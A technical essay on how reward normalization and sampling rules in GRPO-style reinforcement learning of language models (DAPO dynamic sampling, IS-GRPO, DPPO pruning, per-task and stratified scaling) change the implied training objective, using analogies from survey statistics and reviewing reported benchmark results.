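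Suppose a survey divides 80 interviews between two equally large regions whose standard deviations are 1 and 3. Neyman's rule assigns 20 interviews to the first region and 60 to the second. The variance of the estimated national average is then 0.05, compared with 0.0625 for 40 interviews in each. The estimate remains unbiased because each region's average is still weighted by its share of the population.

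In training, $S_h$ corresponds to the noise in a prompt's gradient estimate. If $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ has a similar length on all prompts, this noise is roughly proportional to the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sigma_x$. Neyman's rule then assigns the most samples to prompts that the policy solves about half the time. Bay and Yearick's group-size rule assigns the fewest samples to those prompts, because it is designed for the arcsine objective.

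### Replacing a silent group with a fresh prompt

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, popularized replacing silent groups under the name *dynamic sampling*. The trainer samples 16 responses to each prompt in a batch, drops every group whose answers are all correct or all wrong, and stores the rest. It repeats this with new batches of prompts until it has at least 512 groups. According to the paper, more prompts become all-correct as the policy improves, which leaves fewer useful groups in each batch and makes the update noisier.

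To see what this does to the weights, let $m_x$ be the chance that a group for prompt $x$ is mixed, and let $u_x$ be the prompt's average update when silent groups count as zeros. The average update from a mixed group is then $u_x/m_x$. The trainer draws prompt $x$ with probability $w_x$ and keeps its group with probability $m_x$, so the prompt's share of the kept groups is $w_xm_x/M$, where $M=\sum_x w_xm_x$ is the overall share of mixed groups. Its expected contribution per kept group is

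$$\frac{w_xm_x}{M}\cdot\frac{u_x}{m_x}=\frac{w_xu_x}{M}.$$

The chance of a mixed group cancels, so the filter multiplies every prompt's contribution by the same factor, $1/M$, and leaves the relative weights unchanged. When 44% of groups aren't mixed, the average update per group is 1.8 times as large as without the filter, and the trainer has to generate 1.8 groups for each one it keeps. The factor changes with $M$ during training, but optimizers such as AdamW largely compensate because they divide by a running estimate of the gradient's size.

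Dynamic sampling usually discards groups on hard prompts, so the kept batch contains fewer hard prompts than the data set. Xiong and colleagues object that this biases training toward problems of middling difficulty. But the discarded groups would have contributed nothing to the update, and the few hard groups that survive produce larger updates than the average over all groups on those prompts. The neglect of hard prompts that Xiong and colleagues describe occurs even without the filter, and they trace it to the goal of average accuracy itself. They propose objectives such as $\log p$ instead.

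The filter also doesn't change how the advantages weight the remaining prompts. *DAPO* divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so the easiest and hardest prompts that pass the filter still get extra weight.

The cancellation requires that the discarded groups contribute nothing. *DAPO* leaves out the KL penalty, but if a run adds one to its loss, every group pulls the policy toward the reference model, even a group whose rewards are all equal. With groups of eight, dropping these equal-reward groups would then remove roughly two thirds of the penalty on a prompt with a 5% success rate and almost none on a prompt with a 50% success rate, while leaving the two prompts' relative reward weights unchanged.

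A similar problem arises with penalties for overlong answers. *DAPO* subtracts such a penalty from the reward but filters on correctness alone. If all 16 answers to a prompt are correct and one is too long, the rewards differ and the group would produce a nonzero update, but the filter discards the group. The length penalty therefore affects easy prompts less than the reward function implies. Filtering on the final reward avoids this.

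*DAPO* added dynamic sampling last, which raised the score on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test, from 42% to 50%. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation of a widely used training library, reports a reproduction that reached 50% without dynamic sampling and 52% with it. The test has 30 problems, so two points is less than one problem.

### Redrawing the same prompt

A trainer could instead keep the prompt and sample new groups for it until one is mixed. The prompt's expected contribution is then $w_xu_x/m_x$, and this time nothing cancels the division by $m_x$. With $G=8$, the factor $1/m_x$ is 2.97 at $p=0.05$ and 1.008 at $p=0.5$. It is also the average number of groups the trainer has to draw.

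| Success probability | Silent groups of eight | Factor from redrawing | Weight relative to $p=0.5$, unscaled | Weight relative to $p=0.5$, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 92% | 12.9 | 12.8 | 18.1 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 66% | 2.97 | 2.95 | 3.93 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 17% | 1.20 | 1.19 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 1.008 | 1 | 1 |

Even without scaling, redrawing favors the 5% prompt more than scaling alone does in very large groups, where the ratio is 2.29. So if a trainer stops dividing by the standard deviation in order to optimize average accuracy, redrawing in the sampling code can still change the objective.

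In the earlier example of two prompts that compete for one parameter, an unscaled run stays at $t=0$, where average accuracy is 31%. Redrawing groups of eight gives the harder prompt 6.6 times the easier one's weight at $t=0$, which moves the policy to $t\approx0.62$ and lowers average accuracy to 27.9%. Replacing silent groups with fresh draws from the data set would keep average accuracy at 31%.

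Correcting for the redraws is hard because the trainer does not know $m_x$. Dividing the update by the number of groups drawn gives the wrong weight, since the average of one over that number is 0.55 for the 5% prompt, whereas $m_x$ is 0.34. The only unbiased estimate of $m_x$ based on the number of draws is 1 if the first group is mixed and 0 otherwise, and using it amounts to discarding all the redraws. If the trainer instead continues until a second mixed group appears, it can use a method that J. B. S. Haldane published in 1945. When that takes $N$ groups in total, $1/(N-1)$ is an unbiased estimate of $m_x$, and multiplying the average of the two mixed updates by it restores the original weight on average.

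#### Redrawing on purpose

Xiong and colleagues deliberately redraw answers so that hard prompts count for more. Sampling answers to a prompt until one is correct takes $1/p$ answers on average, where $p$ is the probability that an answer is correct. As in rejection sampling, the average gradient from that correct answer is $\nabla\log p$, so stopping there changes the objective from average accuracy to average log accuracy without requiring an estimate of $p$.

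Their practical version samples up to 32 answers per prompt, then picks a training group of four, half correct and half wrong where possible. It centers the rewards with the success rate $\hat p$ of the whole pool, and the paper's formula multiplies the update by $1/\hat p$ to restore the log weighting. But choosing equal numbers of correct and wrong answers is also unequal sampling, with correct and wrong answers as the strata. For a large pool, it already gives the prompt a weight of

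$$\frac12\left(\frac{1-p}{p}+\frac{p}{1-p}\right),$$

which is 9.5 at $p=0.05$ and 1 at $p=0.5$. Multiplying by $1/\hat p$ as well makes the hard prompt count about 95 times as much as the medium one, instead of the ten times that $\log p$ implies. The paper's printed algorithm leaves out the final multiplication. Its ratio for the hard prompt is then close to ten, but a prompt at 95% success gets the same 9.5, where $\log p$ would give it about half the weight of the medium prompt. Multiplying each correct answer's term by $2\hat p$ and each wrong answer's by $2(1-\hat p)$ would undo the balanced selection, after which $1/\hat p$ would have its intended effect.

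On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the balanced version averaged 47.6% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.3% for GRPO with groups of four, 45.9% for DAPO and 47.3% for GRPO with groups of 16. Each step took 2.8 times as long as a step of GRPO with groups of four. The comparison does not show whether the result came from the additional samples or the heavier weighting.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) instead builds the preference explicitly into the advantage. It keeps DAPO's filter, then amplifies the advantages of correct answers on hard prompts by an amount the trainer sets.

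### Which rule the software follows

*DAPO*'s printed algorithm draws a fresh batch of prompts from the data set whenever the store of mixed groups is too small. verl does the same. Its example configuration generates groups for 1,536 prompts at a time to fill a training batch of 512, and stops with an error if ten rounds are not enough. NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* also describes a store that fills up across batches of prompts, keeping groups whose rewards have a nonzero standard deviation. Both libraries discard surplus mixed groups, which is harmless as long as the choice does not depend on the groups' contents. Keeping whichever groups finish first, for example, would favor prompts with short answers.

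Other documentation is less clear. Swift's describes generating until the batch is full, up to a maximum number of attempts, but does not specify whether the prompts are new. RLinf's *Decoupled Clip and Dynamic sAmpling Policy Optimization (DAPO)* describes "resampling until a group contains both correct and incorrect answers," with a limit of five attempts. Read literally, this means resampling the same prompt, but a user would need to check the code to confirm it. A limit of five groups in total would reduce the factor at $p=0.05$ and $G=8$ only from 2.97 to 2.59.

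The distinction also matters for Bay and Yearick's simulation, in which the DAPO variant improved the hardest prompts fastest but sampled 3.5 times as many groups. Every prompt in the simulation draws a group at every step, and the DAPO variant resamples silent groups, apparently for the same prompt. The speedup therefore probably comes from this redrawing rather than from DAPO's own rule. Their formula for DAPO's update on a single group is the same as GRPO's, because the groups DAPO drops already have zero standard deviation.

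### Sampling in proportion to the standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective when the run draws prompts at their original rates. If the run also draws them in proportion to their standard deviations, the division becomes the Horvitz–Thompson correction. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, build a method called IS-GRPO on this fact (IS stands for importance sampling). With $n$ equally frequent prompts, it draws prompt $i$ with probability $\sigma_i/\sum_j\sigma_j$ and uses the update $\nabla J_i/(2\sigma_i)$. The expected update is

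$$\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}\cdot\frac{\nabla J_i}{2\sigma_i}=\frac{n}{2\sum_j\sigma_j}\,\nabla J,$$

which is the plain gradient of average reward times a factor common to all prompts. For two prompts with success rates of 5% and 50%, the standard deviations are 0.22 and 0.5. The run draws the hard prompt 30% of the time and the medium one 70% of the time, and the weights 4.6 and 2 exactly offset the difference. If the prompts have unequal frequencies $w_i$, drawing them in proportion to $w_i\sigma_i$, as Neyman's rule suggests, gives the same result.

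The proof assumes that the trainer knows every $\sigma_i$ under the current policy. Measuring them all would require new answers to every prompt in the data set at every step, so Ge and colleagues keep a running estimate $s_i$ for each prompt. It starts at 0.5, the largest possible value. Whenever the trainer draws the prompt, the estimate becomes 90% of its old value plus 10% of the standard deviation in the new group of eight. The trainer draws prompts in proportion to $s_i$ but still divides each update by the new group's standard deviation, so $s_i$ and the divisor no longer cancel.

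At the start, all the estimates are equal, so the method is ordinary GRPO. Later, small groups bias it in two ways. In groups of eight, a prompt with a 5% success rate has an average standard deviation and an average scaled update that are both only about half their large-group values. The prompt is drawn less often, because its estimate settles near that low average standard deviation, and its average update is smaller when it is drawn. If success rates stay constant, it ends up with about a third of the weight of a prompt with a 50% success rate, whereas the exact method would weight the two equally. The estimates also lag because they include old samples, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. If training on other problems raises a prompt's success rate from 2% to 30%, the run continues to draw it rarely until enough new groups have raised its estimate.

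These errors need not bias the update. The trainer knows $s_i$ exactly because it used $s_i$ to draw the prompt, so it can divide the centered rewards by $s_i$ instead of by the new group's standard deviation. The sampling rate then cancels, however inaccurate it is, and only the usual factor $(G-1)/G$ remains. An outdated $s_i$ still makes the update noisier, especially if $s_i$ is very small, because the prompt is then rarely drawn and gets a very large weight when it is. A lower limit on $s_i$ reduces this noise but produces more silent groups.

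### Skipping prompts before generating answers

In *Unbiased Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Group-Based Policy Optimization*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) use inverse weights to save computation. Their method, DPPO, ranks prompts by the average absolute advantage in their most recent groups. For scaled 0/1 rewards, this average is twice the group's standard deviation, so the ranking favors prompts with mixed results, similar to Neyman's rule. DPPO always keeps the top half and skips each prompt in the bottom half with a fixed probability, before generating any answers to it. A skipped prompt keeps its old score until it is next selected.

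The weight of a kept prompt is

$$\frac{\text{share of prompts kept}}{1-\text{its probability of being skipped}}.$$

If the run skips each prompt in the bottom half with 90% probability, it keeps about 55% of all prompts. Prompts from the top half then get a weight of 0.55 and survivors from the bottom half a weight of 5.5, which compensates for the tenfold difference in sampling rates. Because the weights use the actual skipping probabilities, outdated scores affect which prompts the run skips but not the accuracy of the correction.

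DPPO applies the same procedure to individual answers after generating them, which saves computation in the gradient step. Only answers whose absolute advantage is at most the group's average can be removed. In a group with two correct answers out of eight, these are the six wrong ones. At a removal probability of 90%, each wrong answer has a one in ten chance of being kept, and if kept it counts ten times as much relative to the correct ones as it otherwise would. All six are removed in 53% of such groups. The expected update is unchanged, but individual updates become much noisier.

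Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with groups of five. With 90% pruning for both prompts and answers, they report these results on the test sets of the two training collections.

| Model and data | GPU hours, GRPO | GPU hours, DPPO | Accuracy, GRPO | Accuracy, DPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 64.7 | 26.0 | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 137.0 | 57.9 | 77.0% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 78.9 | 29.8 | 94.9% | 95.4% |
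| Qwen3-8B, MATH | 137.4 | 72.3 | 77.4% | 79.1% |

Part of the time saved comes from packing short sequences together, which does not depend on pruning. In a milder setting with 50% pruning, packing increased the speedup from 1.52 to 1.68 times. The gains in accuracy are harder to explain, because correct weights only preserve the expected update while pruning adds noise. Unbiasedness alone therefore gives no reason to expect a better policy. On six mathematics benchmarks with Qwen3-4B, DPPO averaged 36.8% and GRPO 33.4%, while two earlier pruning methods without such weights, GRESO and CPPO, averaged 35.1% and 31.6%. GRESO and CPPO also choose what to prune differently from DPPO, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights.

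DPPO is unbiased relative to GRPO's scaled update, so it also reproduces the weights implied by that update. To keep average accuracy as the goal instead, a trainer would apply the same inverse weights to rewards that are centered but not scaled.

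## Choosing what to normalize within: prompt, task, batch or type of behavior

A trainer who wants rewards on a common scale can divide them by a standard deviation computed separately for each prompt, or by one shared across all the prompts in a task or batch.

### One ratio per stratum or one for all

Survey statisticians face the same choice. Suppose they want a country's average spending on food, and tax records give the exact average income in every region. Spending rises with income, so the records help to correct a sample that happens to be too rich or too poor. A *separate* ratio estimator makes the correction region by region. It divides each region's sampled spending by its sampled income, multiplies by the region's true average income, and averages the results using population shares. A *combined* ratio estimator averages spending and income over all regions first and then forms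 a single ratio:

$$\text{separate: }\sum_h W_h\,\bar X_h\,\frac{\bar y_h}{\bar x_h},\qquad\text{combined: }\bar X\,\frac{\sum_h W_h\bar y_h}{\sum_h W_h\bar x_h}.$$

Here $W_h$ is region $h$'s share of the population, $\bar y_h$ and $\bar x_h$ are the average spending and income in its sample, and $\bar X_h$ and $\bar X$ are the true average incomes of the region and the country.

With large samples, both estimators give the right answer. With small ones, the separate estimator has a bias that does not shrink as regions are added. Suppose each regional estimate is 2% too high on average and has a standard error of 20%. Over 100 equally large regions, the standard error of the national figure falls to 2%, and over 2,500 regions it falls to 0.4%, but the national figure is still 2% too high on average. The bias of the combined estimator does shrink as regions are added, because it depends on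 the size of the whole sample.

In training, let $N_x$ again be prompt $x$'s update from centered rewards and $S_x$ the standard deviation of its group. With $B$ prompts in a batch, the two rules are

$$\text{per prompt: }\frac1B\sum_x\frac{N_x}{S_x},\qquad\text{per batch: }\frac{1}{S_{\text{batch}}}\cdot\frac1B\sum_x N_x .$$

Per-prompt scaling is a separate ratio estimator that omits a step. The survey multiplies each ratio by $\bar X_h$, but per-prompt scaling doesn't make the corresponding multiplication by the prompt's true standard deviation. As a result, even very large groups give the gradient of an objective other than average reward, and small groups add ratio bias. IS-GRPO's plan to draw prompts in proportion to their standard deviations would supply the missing multiplication. Averaging over more prompts makes the update less noisy but leaves the extra weight on hard prompts unchanged,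 so the update gets no closer to the gradient of average reward.

Batch scaling divides by one standard deviation computed over the whole batch, so it doesn't change the relative weights that the data set and the rewards give to prompts within a step. A small bias remains between steps, because a batch that happens to contain many hard prompts has a smaller standard deviation and so gets a slightly larger update. For example, batches of 128 prompts might be drawn at random from a data set in which half the prompts have a 5% success rate and half have 50%. With groups of eight, the harder prompts then get about 0.3% more weight over many steps, compared with 33% under per-prompt scaling.

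For 0/1 rewards and very large batches, the batch's standard deviation is $\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)}$, where $\bar p$ is the average success rate over all prompts. Integrating as in the single-prompt case shows that dividing by this standard deviation changes the objective to $2\arcsin\sqrt{\bar p}$. This objective increases with $\bar p$, so the policy with the highest average accuracy also maximizes the objective, even when prompts compete for the same parameters. In the earlier two-prompt example, batch scaling therefore ends at the same policy as the unscaled run, which is more accurate than the compromise that per-prompt scaling reaches in large groups.

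### What the optimizer does with a common factor

Most of these runs use the AdamW optimizer, which already adjusts for the size of the gradient. For every parameter it keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient and a running average $v$ of the squared gradient, and it moves the parameter by

$$\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant of the optimizer's own. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies both $m$ and $\sqrt v$ by ten, and the step stays the same. Fontana, Simoni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for GRPO and its relatives, on the condition that the loss contains no KL penalty and that $\epsilon$ is negligible. PyTorch's default $\epsilon$ is $10^{-8}$, but they note that some reinforcement learning code uses $10^{-5}$, which can be comparable to small gradients. The size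 of the rewards then matters again.

The proof also assumes the factor is constant, but a batch's standard deviation changes as the policy learns. With PyTorch's default settings, $v$ averages over roughly the last thousand steps, which is longer than many of these runs. If gradients double after a long steady period, AdamW's steps are still 76% larger than before a hundred steps later. Batch scaling therefore works like a learning rate that rises slowly as rewards become more uniform, and AdamW offsets part of the rise.

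AdamW offers no such protection against per-prompt divisors, because it receives only the sum of all the prompts' gradients, and the unequal weights have already changed that sum's direction.

A common divisor has a lasting effect when the loss includes a KL penalty. As the standard deviation falls, the divisor weakens the penalty relative to the reward, as a per-prompt divisor does, but by the same amount for every prompt. If average success on 0/1 rewards rises from 50% to 95%, a penalty whose coefficient was tuned at the start will be 2.3 times weaker relative to the reward by the end.

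### What a pooled standard deviation measures

Suppose a batch contains two prompts, one with a success rate of 10% and one with 90%. Each has a standard deviation of 0.3. Pooled together, their rewards average 0.5 and have a standard deviation of 0.5. The pooled figure is larger because it mixes two kinds of variation:

$$\sigma_{\text{pooled}}^2=\mathbb E_x(\sigma_x^2)+\operatorname{Var}_x(J_x).$$

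The first term is the average variance within prompts, which is 0.09 here. The second is the variance between the prompts' average rewards, which is 0.16, so the total is 0.25.

Lv, Mei and colleagues (2026) point out in *GoLongRL* that subtracting each prompt's mean reward leaves only the variation within prompts. Differences between prompts reflect difficulty, or a grader's tendency to score some subjects higher than others. Suppose a reward model scores answers about poetry around +3 and answers about code around −2, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each prompt. Centering removes the gap between the two levels, but the standard deviation of the pooled raw rewards still includes it and is 2.55. Dividing by 2.55 makes every advantage about five times smaller than dividing by 0.5 would. A trainer can avoid this by centering first and taking the standard deviation of the centered rewards.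 When all groups have the same size, the result is the root mean square of the prompts' own standard deviations.

Rewards can be divided by their pooled standard deviation or by their root mean square after subtracting each prompt's mean. The choice affects little more than the learning rate when the whole batch shares one divisor, but it changes how much each task counts when each has its own. For example, two tasks might both use 0/1 rewards, with a success rate of 50% on every prompt in task A, and 10% on half the prompts in task B and 90% on the other half. Both tasks have a pooled standard deviation of 0.5, so dividing by it treats them alike. The root mean square is 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, so dividing by it gives B's prompts 1.67 times the weight of A's.

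The pooled rule also has a simple implied objective here. With 0/1 rewards and many samples, it performs gradient ascent on

$$\sum_k W_k\,2\arcsin\sqrt{\bar p_k},$$

where $\bar p_k$ is the average success rate on task $k$ and $W_k$ is the task's share of the prompts. Within a task, a percentage point counts the same on every prompt. Between tasks, the arcsine returns, with its extra weight on tasks that the policy nearly always or almost never solves. The root mean square depends on how success is spread over a task's prompts as well as on the average, so in general no fixed objective corresponds to it.

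### Mixtures of tasks

A single run often trains on tasks whose rewards have different ranges. In *OneThinker*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained one model on ten kinds of image and video tasks. The accuracy reward was at most 1 for a math answer, but it could reach 3 for outlining an object in an image and 4 for outlining one in a video, because those rewards added up three and four scores of up to 1 each. Whoever wrote the graders set these ranges, and without scaling, the tasks with the widest spread of rewards tend to have the most influence on training.

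Researchers disagree about which tasks those are. Lv and colleagues expect partial-credit scores, such as F1 (which measures the overlap between an answer and the correct one), to produce larger gradients than 0/1 rewards. Feng and colleagues expect all-or-nothing tasks such as math to dominate partial-credit tasks such as locating an object. For scores between 0 and 1, Feng and colleagues are right when the tasks have the same average score on each prompt. A score in this range is never smaller than its square, so scores with average $J_x$ have variance at most $J_x(1-J_x)$, and 0/1 rewards reach that maximum.

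Dividing by each task's standard deviation determines how much a gain on one task counts relative to a gain on another. If math rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5 and essay grades have one of 10 points, then raising math success by five percentage points counts as much as raising the average essay grade by one point, since each is a tenth of a standard deviation. This is a decision about the tasks' relative importance, though it may be reasonable when nobody can say what an essay point is worth. The weighting also changes during training. When the policy masters math and the standard deviation of math rewards falls to 0.22, the same five-point gain counts as much as 2.3 essay points. A trainer who wants fixed weights can measure the standard deviations once, before training, and keep them as constants. The objective is then an ordinary weighted sum of average rewards.

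#### Three ways to compute a task's divisor

Three projects scale by task, and each computes the divisor differently.

| | AgentRL | OneThinker | GoLongRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Five agent tasks, such as web shopping and database queries | Ten kinds of image and video tasks | Nine kinds of questions about long documents |
| Divisor | Standard deviation of the advantages of all tokens in the task's current batch | Moving average of the pooled standard deviation of rewards | Root mean square of the prompts' own standard deviations |
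| Share of each task | Roughly equal | Image and video data balanced | From 34% down to 0.5% |

*AgentRL* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the mean of a task's token-level advantages and divides by their standard deviation. Longer attempts contain more tokens, so they affect the standard deviation more. The effect on the prompts' weights depends on the input advantages. If these are centered rewards, all prompts in the task share one divisor and keep their relative weights. If they are already GRPO advantages, the weights from GRPO's per-prompt division remain, and the second division mainly compensates for silent groups. Every mixed group then has a standard deviation of 1 and every silent group has 0. If a quarter of a task's groups are mixed and all attempts are equally long, the task's standard deviation is 0.5, and dividing by it doubles the task's updates.

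OneThinker's moving average keeps 99% of its old value at each step, so the latest 69 steps carry half of its weight. The current group barely affects its own divisor, which removes nearly all of the ratio bias. Feng and colleagues limit advantages to between −5 and 5 because the average is unreliable early in training. Their divisor pools raw rewards, so it includes differences in difficulty between prompts.

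GoLongRL's rule leaves those differences out, but it works only when a batch contains several prompts from the same task. Only 120 of the 22,965 training examples are ranking tasks, so a batch of 128 prompts contains 0.7 of them on average. About 70% of the batches that contain any ranking prompts contain exactly one. The root mean square is then just that prompt's own standard deviation, and the rule reduces to per-prompt scaling. A moving average across batches would avoid this.

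Lv and colleagues measured how far each rule equalizes the nine tasks. They computed the average absolute advantage for each task, then the coefficient of variation across tasks (the standard deviation divided by the mean). It was 0.54 with centering alone, 0.34 with GRPO and 0.18 with their own rule. This measures the size of advantages on one prompt but not how often each task appears. The ranking task has a share of only 0.5%, so it has little influence on the run under any of the three rules. AgentRL repeats its smaller data sets until all five tasks appear about equally often, which can matter more than the choice of divisor.

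#### What the ablations found

Feng and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model with three advantage rules and averaged the benchmark scores for each type of task.

| Task type | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | Per-task moving average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 67.2 | 67.6 | 69.8 |
| Finding a moment in a video | 46.9 | 46.3 | 49.7 |
| Finding an object in an image | 86.5 | 88.2 | 89.2 |
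| Finding both in a video | 34.5 | 34.0 | 38.1 |
| Tracking an object | 65.5 | 67.8 | 73.0 |
| Outlining an object | 62.3 | 61.2 | 64.2 |

Per-task scaling came first on all six task types, by 1.0 to 5.2 points over the better of GRPO and Dr. GRPO, which each beat the other on three. This is the best evidence among the three projects that the divisor's scope matters. The results fit the paper's explanation less well. If partial-credit tasks lose influence without scaling, Dr. GRPO, which omits it, should do worst on them, yet it beat GRPO on tracking and on finding objects in images, both of which give partial credit.

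In AgentRL's ablation, a 14-billion-parameter model had an average success rate of 65.0% with the full method. The average fell to 60.7% without a technique that lets older copies of the policy choose some of the actions, and to 59.4% without per-task normalization. It is unclear whether the last run also lacked the other technique. If it did, normalization added 1.3 percentage points, and if not, it added 5.6. In a separate comparison, one model trained on all five tasks averaged 67.7%, and choosing the best of five specialists for each task gave an average of 67.8%. The tasks therefore seem to compete little for the model's capacity, and their relative weights may affect the speed of learning more than the final policy.

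GoLongRL's average over six benchmarks rose from 62.2 with GRPO to 63.0 with the new method. But the method also strengthens the reward for correct answers on hard prompts and weakens it on easy ones, and Lv and colleagues did not test the task divisor alone. The gain depends on a setting that determines how the method estimates difficulty. Two of the four values they tried gave averages of 61.3 and 61.5, below plain GRPO. Results on individual benchmarks were mixed, with a gain of 4.5 points on questions that span many documents and a loss of 2.0 on a retrieval test.

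Putting tasks on an equal scale does not make them progress at the same pace either. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Pacing Policy Optimization for Multi-Task Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained a smaller model with AgentRL's method and tracked the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, on each task. The policy soon settled into nearly fixed behavior on some tasks while it was still exploring on others, and late in training the entropy sometimes jumped. They conclude that per-task normalization ignores differences in the pace of learning. Scaling may even widen these differences. As a task nears full success, its rewards become uniform and its unscaled updates would shrink, but dividing by a shrinking standard deviation partly offsets this. Hu and colleagues keep the same divisor and adjust clipping for each task, allowing smaller policy changes where entropy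 has fallen furthest. They report a higher average success rate than AgentRL's method.

### Do large gradients mean large learning gains?

Equalizing advantages would equalize the tasks' influence if gradients were proportional to advantages. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, tested this with standard GRPO on three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. They drew all tasks with equal probability and estimated the squared length of each task's gradient. Noise inflates this estimate, so they split each batch in half and took the dot product of the two halves' gradients, which removes the inflation on average. They used only the last attention block to save computation.

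In a mixture of programming, financial questions, number puzzles and competition math, the squared gradient norm for programming was up to 15 times that for math. In a mixture of three math collections, the squared norm for simple arithmetic was up to 33 times that for the others, so the norm itself was up to 5.7 times as large. These imbalances arose even though GRPO had already scaled the rewards within each prompt. Larger advantages went with larger gradients within a task but not across tasks, and prompt length, response length and success rate did not explain the differences between tasks either.

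Per-prompt scaling could explain part of the arithmetic result. The 7-billion-parameter model ended with 99% accuracy on arithmetic, and GRPO gives extra weight to prompts that the policy nearly always solves. In the groups of 16 that Wu and colleagues used, a prompt with a 98% success rate has 1.9 times the implied weight of one with a 50% success rate. That multiplies the squared gradient by about 3.5, which is much less than a factor of 33.

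Wu and colleagues found that the tasks with the largest gradients did not always gain the most, so a large gradient may not justify a task's influence on training. They measured gains by comparing each task's average training reward shortly before and shortly after several points in the run. Programming had the largest gradients in its mixture and some of the smallest gains. Arithmetic improved early, but from the middle of the run it had the smallest gains of the three tasks while its gradient remained the largest.

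One task can have a larger gradient than another without having more room to improve. Suppose a task's reward falls short of its maximum by $\frac c2 d^2$, where $d$ is the distance from the best parameter value and $c$ is the curvature. The slope is $cd$, and its square, $c^2d^2$, is $2c$ times the shortfall. Within one task, a larger gradient therefore means a larger shortfall. But if two tasks have the same shortfall and one has 33 times the curvature, its squared gradient is also 33 times as large. Wu and colleagues make the same argument with general bounds on curvature.

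Wu and colleagues also tried sampling tasks with larger gradients more often, while giving every task at least a 10% chance. Average test accuracy was 0.4 to 3.7 points lower than with equal sampling in five of six comparisons and 0.9 points higher in the sixth, so gradient size is a poor guide to where training effort should go. They did not test making all gradients equal, and their results don't show that the trainer should do so. The results do undercut the reasoning behind GoLongRL's divisor, which assumes that the length of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ varies little compared with the rewards.

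### Grouping answers by what the model did

Prompts and tasks are set before the policy answers, but a trainer can also group the answers to one prompt by what the policy did and normalize rewards within each type of behavior. *Stratified GRPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that can query a search engine. It puts answers to the same question that used the same number of searches into one stratum, then subtracts the stratum's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the stratum's standard deviation.

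Suppose the policy answers a question 20 times, searching in half of the attempts. Searching leads to a correct answer 60% of the time and not searching 30% of the time. Centering then gives these advantages, before any scaling:

| Answers | Centered on all 20 | Centered within stratum |
|---|---|---|
| 6 with search, correct | +0.55 | +0.40 |
| 4 with search, wrong | −0.45 | −0.60 |
| 3 without search, correct | +0.55 | +0.70 |
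| 7 without search, wrong | −0.45 | −0.30 |
| Average with search | +0.15 | 0 |
| Average without search | −0.15 | 0 |

Ordinary centering makes searching more likely because searching works better than answering without it. Stratified centering gives both behaviors an average advantage of zero, so the policy learns to do each one better but doesn't learn which to choose.

The product rule identifies what is missing. Let $q_k$ be the probability that the policy makes $k$ searches and $\mu_k$ the average reward when it does. The prompt's average reward is $J_x=\sum_k q_k\mu_k$, so

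$$\nabla J_x=\sum_k q_k\nabla\mu_k+\sum_k\mu_k\nabla q_k .$$

The first sum improves the answers within each stratum. The second moves the policy toward strata with higher rewards. To see which part survives, split the gradient for an answer in stratum $k$ into two pieces:

$$\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x,k)+\nabla\log q_k .$$

The last piece is the same for every answer in the stratum. The centered rewards in the stratum average to zero, so their product with it also averages to zero, and the whole second sum disappears. With very large groups, dividing by the stratum's standard deviation $\sigma_k$ leaves

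$$\sum_k\frac{q_k}{\sigma_k}\nabla\mu_k .$$

Zhu and colleagues prove this result, but they describe the missing part as a bias of ordinary GRPO. An answer's ordinary centered reward equals its stratified centered reward plus the difference between the stratum's mean and the overall mean, here +0.15 or −0.15. They call this difference "cross-stratum bias" and argue that it unfairly penalizes answers from strata with low rewards. If the goal is average reward, the difference reflects the fact that searching works better, and removing it introduces a bias. They prove that the stratified update is unbiased for a different target, the weighted sum of gradients within strata.

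They also prove that stratification reduces the variance of the advantages. In the example, it falls from 0.2475 to 0.225. The 0.0225 removed is exactly the variance between the two strata's means. This was part of the signal, so the lower variance does not make the estimate of $\nabla J_x$ more accurate.

A survey can compare people within regions because it does not change the regions' population shares. But the policy itself chooses how often to search, and training is supposed to change that. Centering by stratum is harmless when the policy cannot influence the stratum, for example when the stratum is the topic of the question. This condition appears in one of the paper's lemmas, which shows that the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ within a stratum is zero only if the stratum's probability does not depend on the parameters.

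#### Why it may have worked anyway

Zhu and colleagues reported large gains. They trained two versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on questions with 0/1 rewards, in groups of eight, and tested them on seven question-answering benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | Stratified only | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B Base | 33.3 | 36.7 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B Instruct | 29.2 | 39.9 | 40.5 |

The largest gain, 11.3 points, is on the Instruct model, but it partly reflects a difference in stability, because the GRPO run collapsed during training. On the Base model, where GRPO did not collapse, the gain was 8.3 points. Almost all of that gain came from questions that require several facts in sequence. The score on one such benchmark, Bamboogle, rose from 12.9 to 42.7, while scores on the three benchmarks of simpler questions changed by less than a point. The stratified policy learned to search about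 2.5 times per question, while the Base model trained with GRPO stayed at about one.

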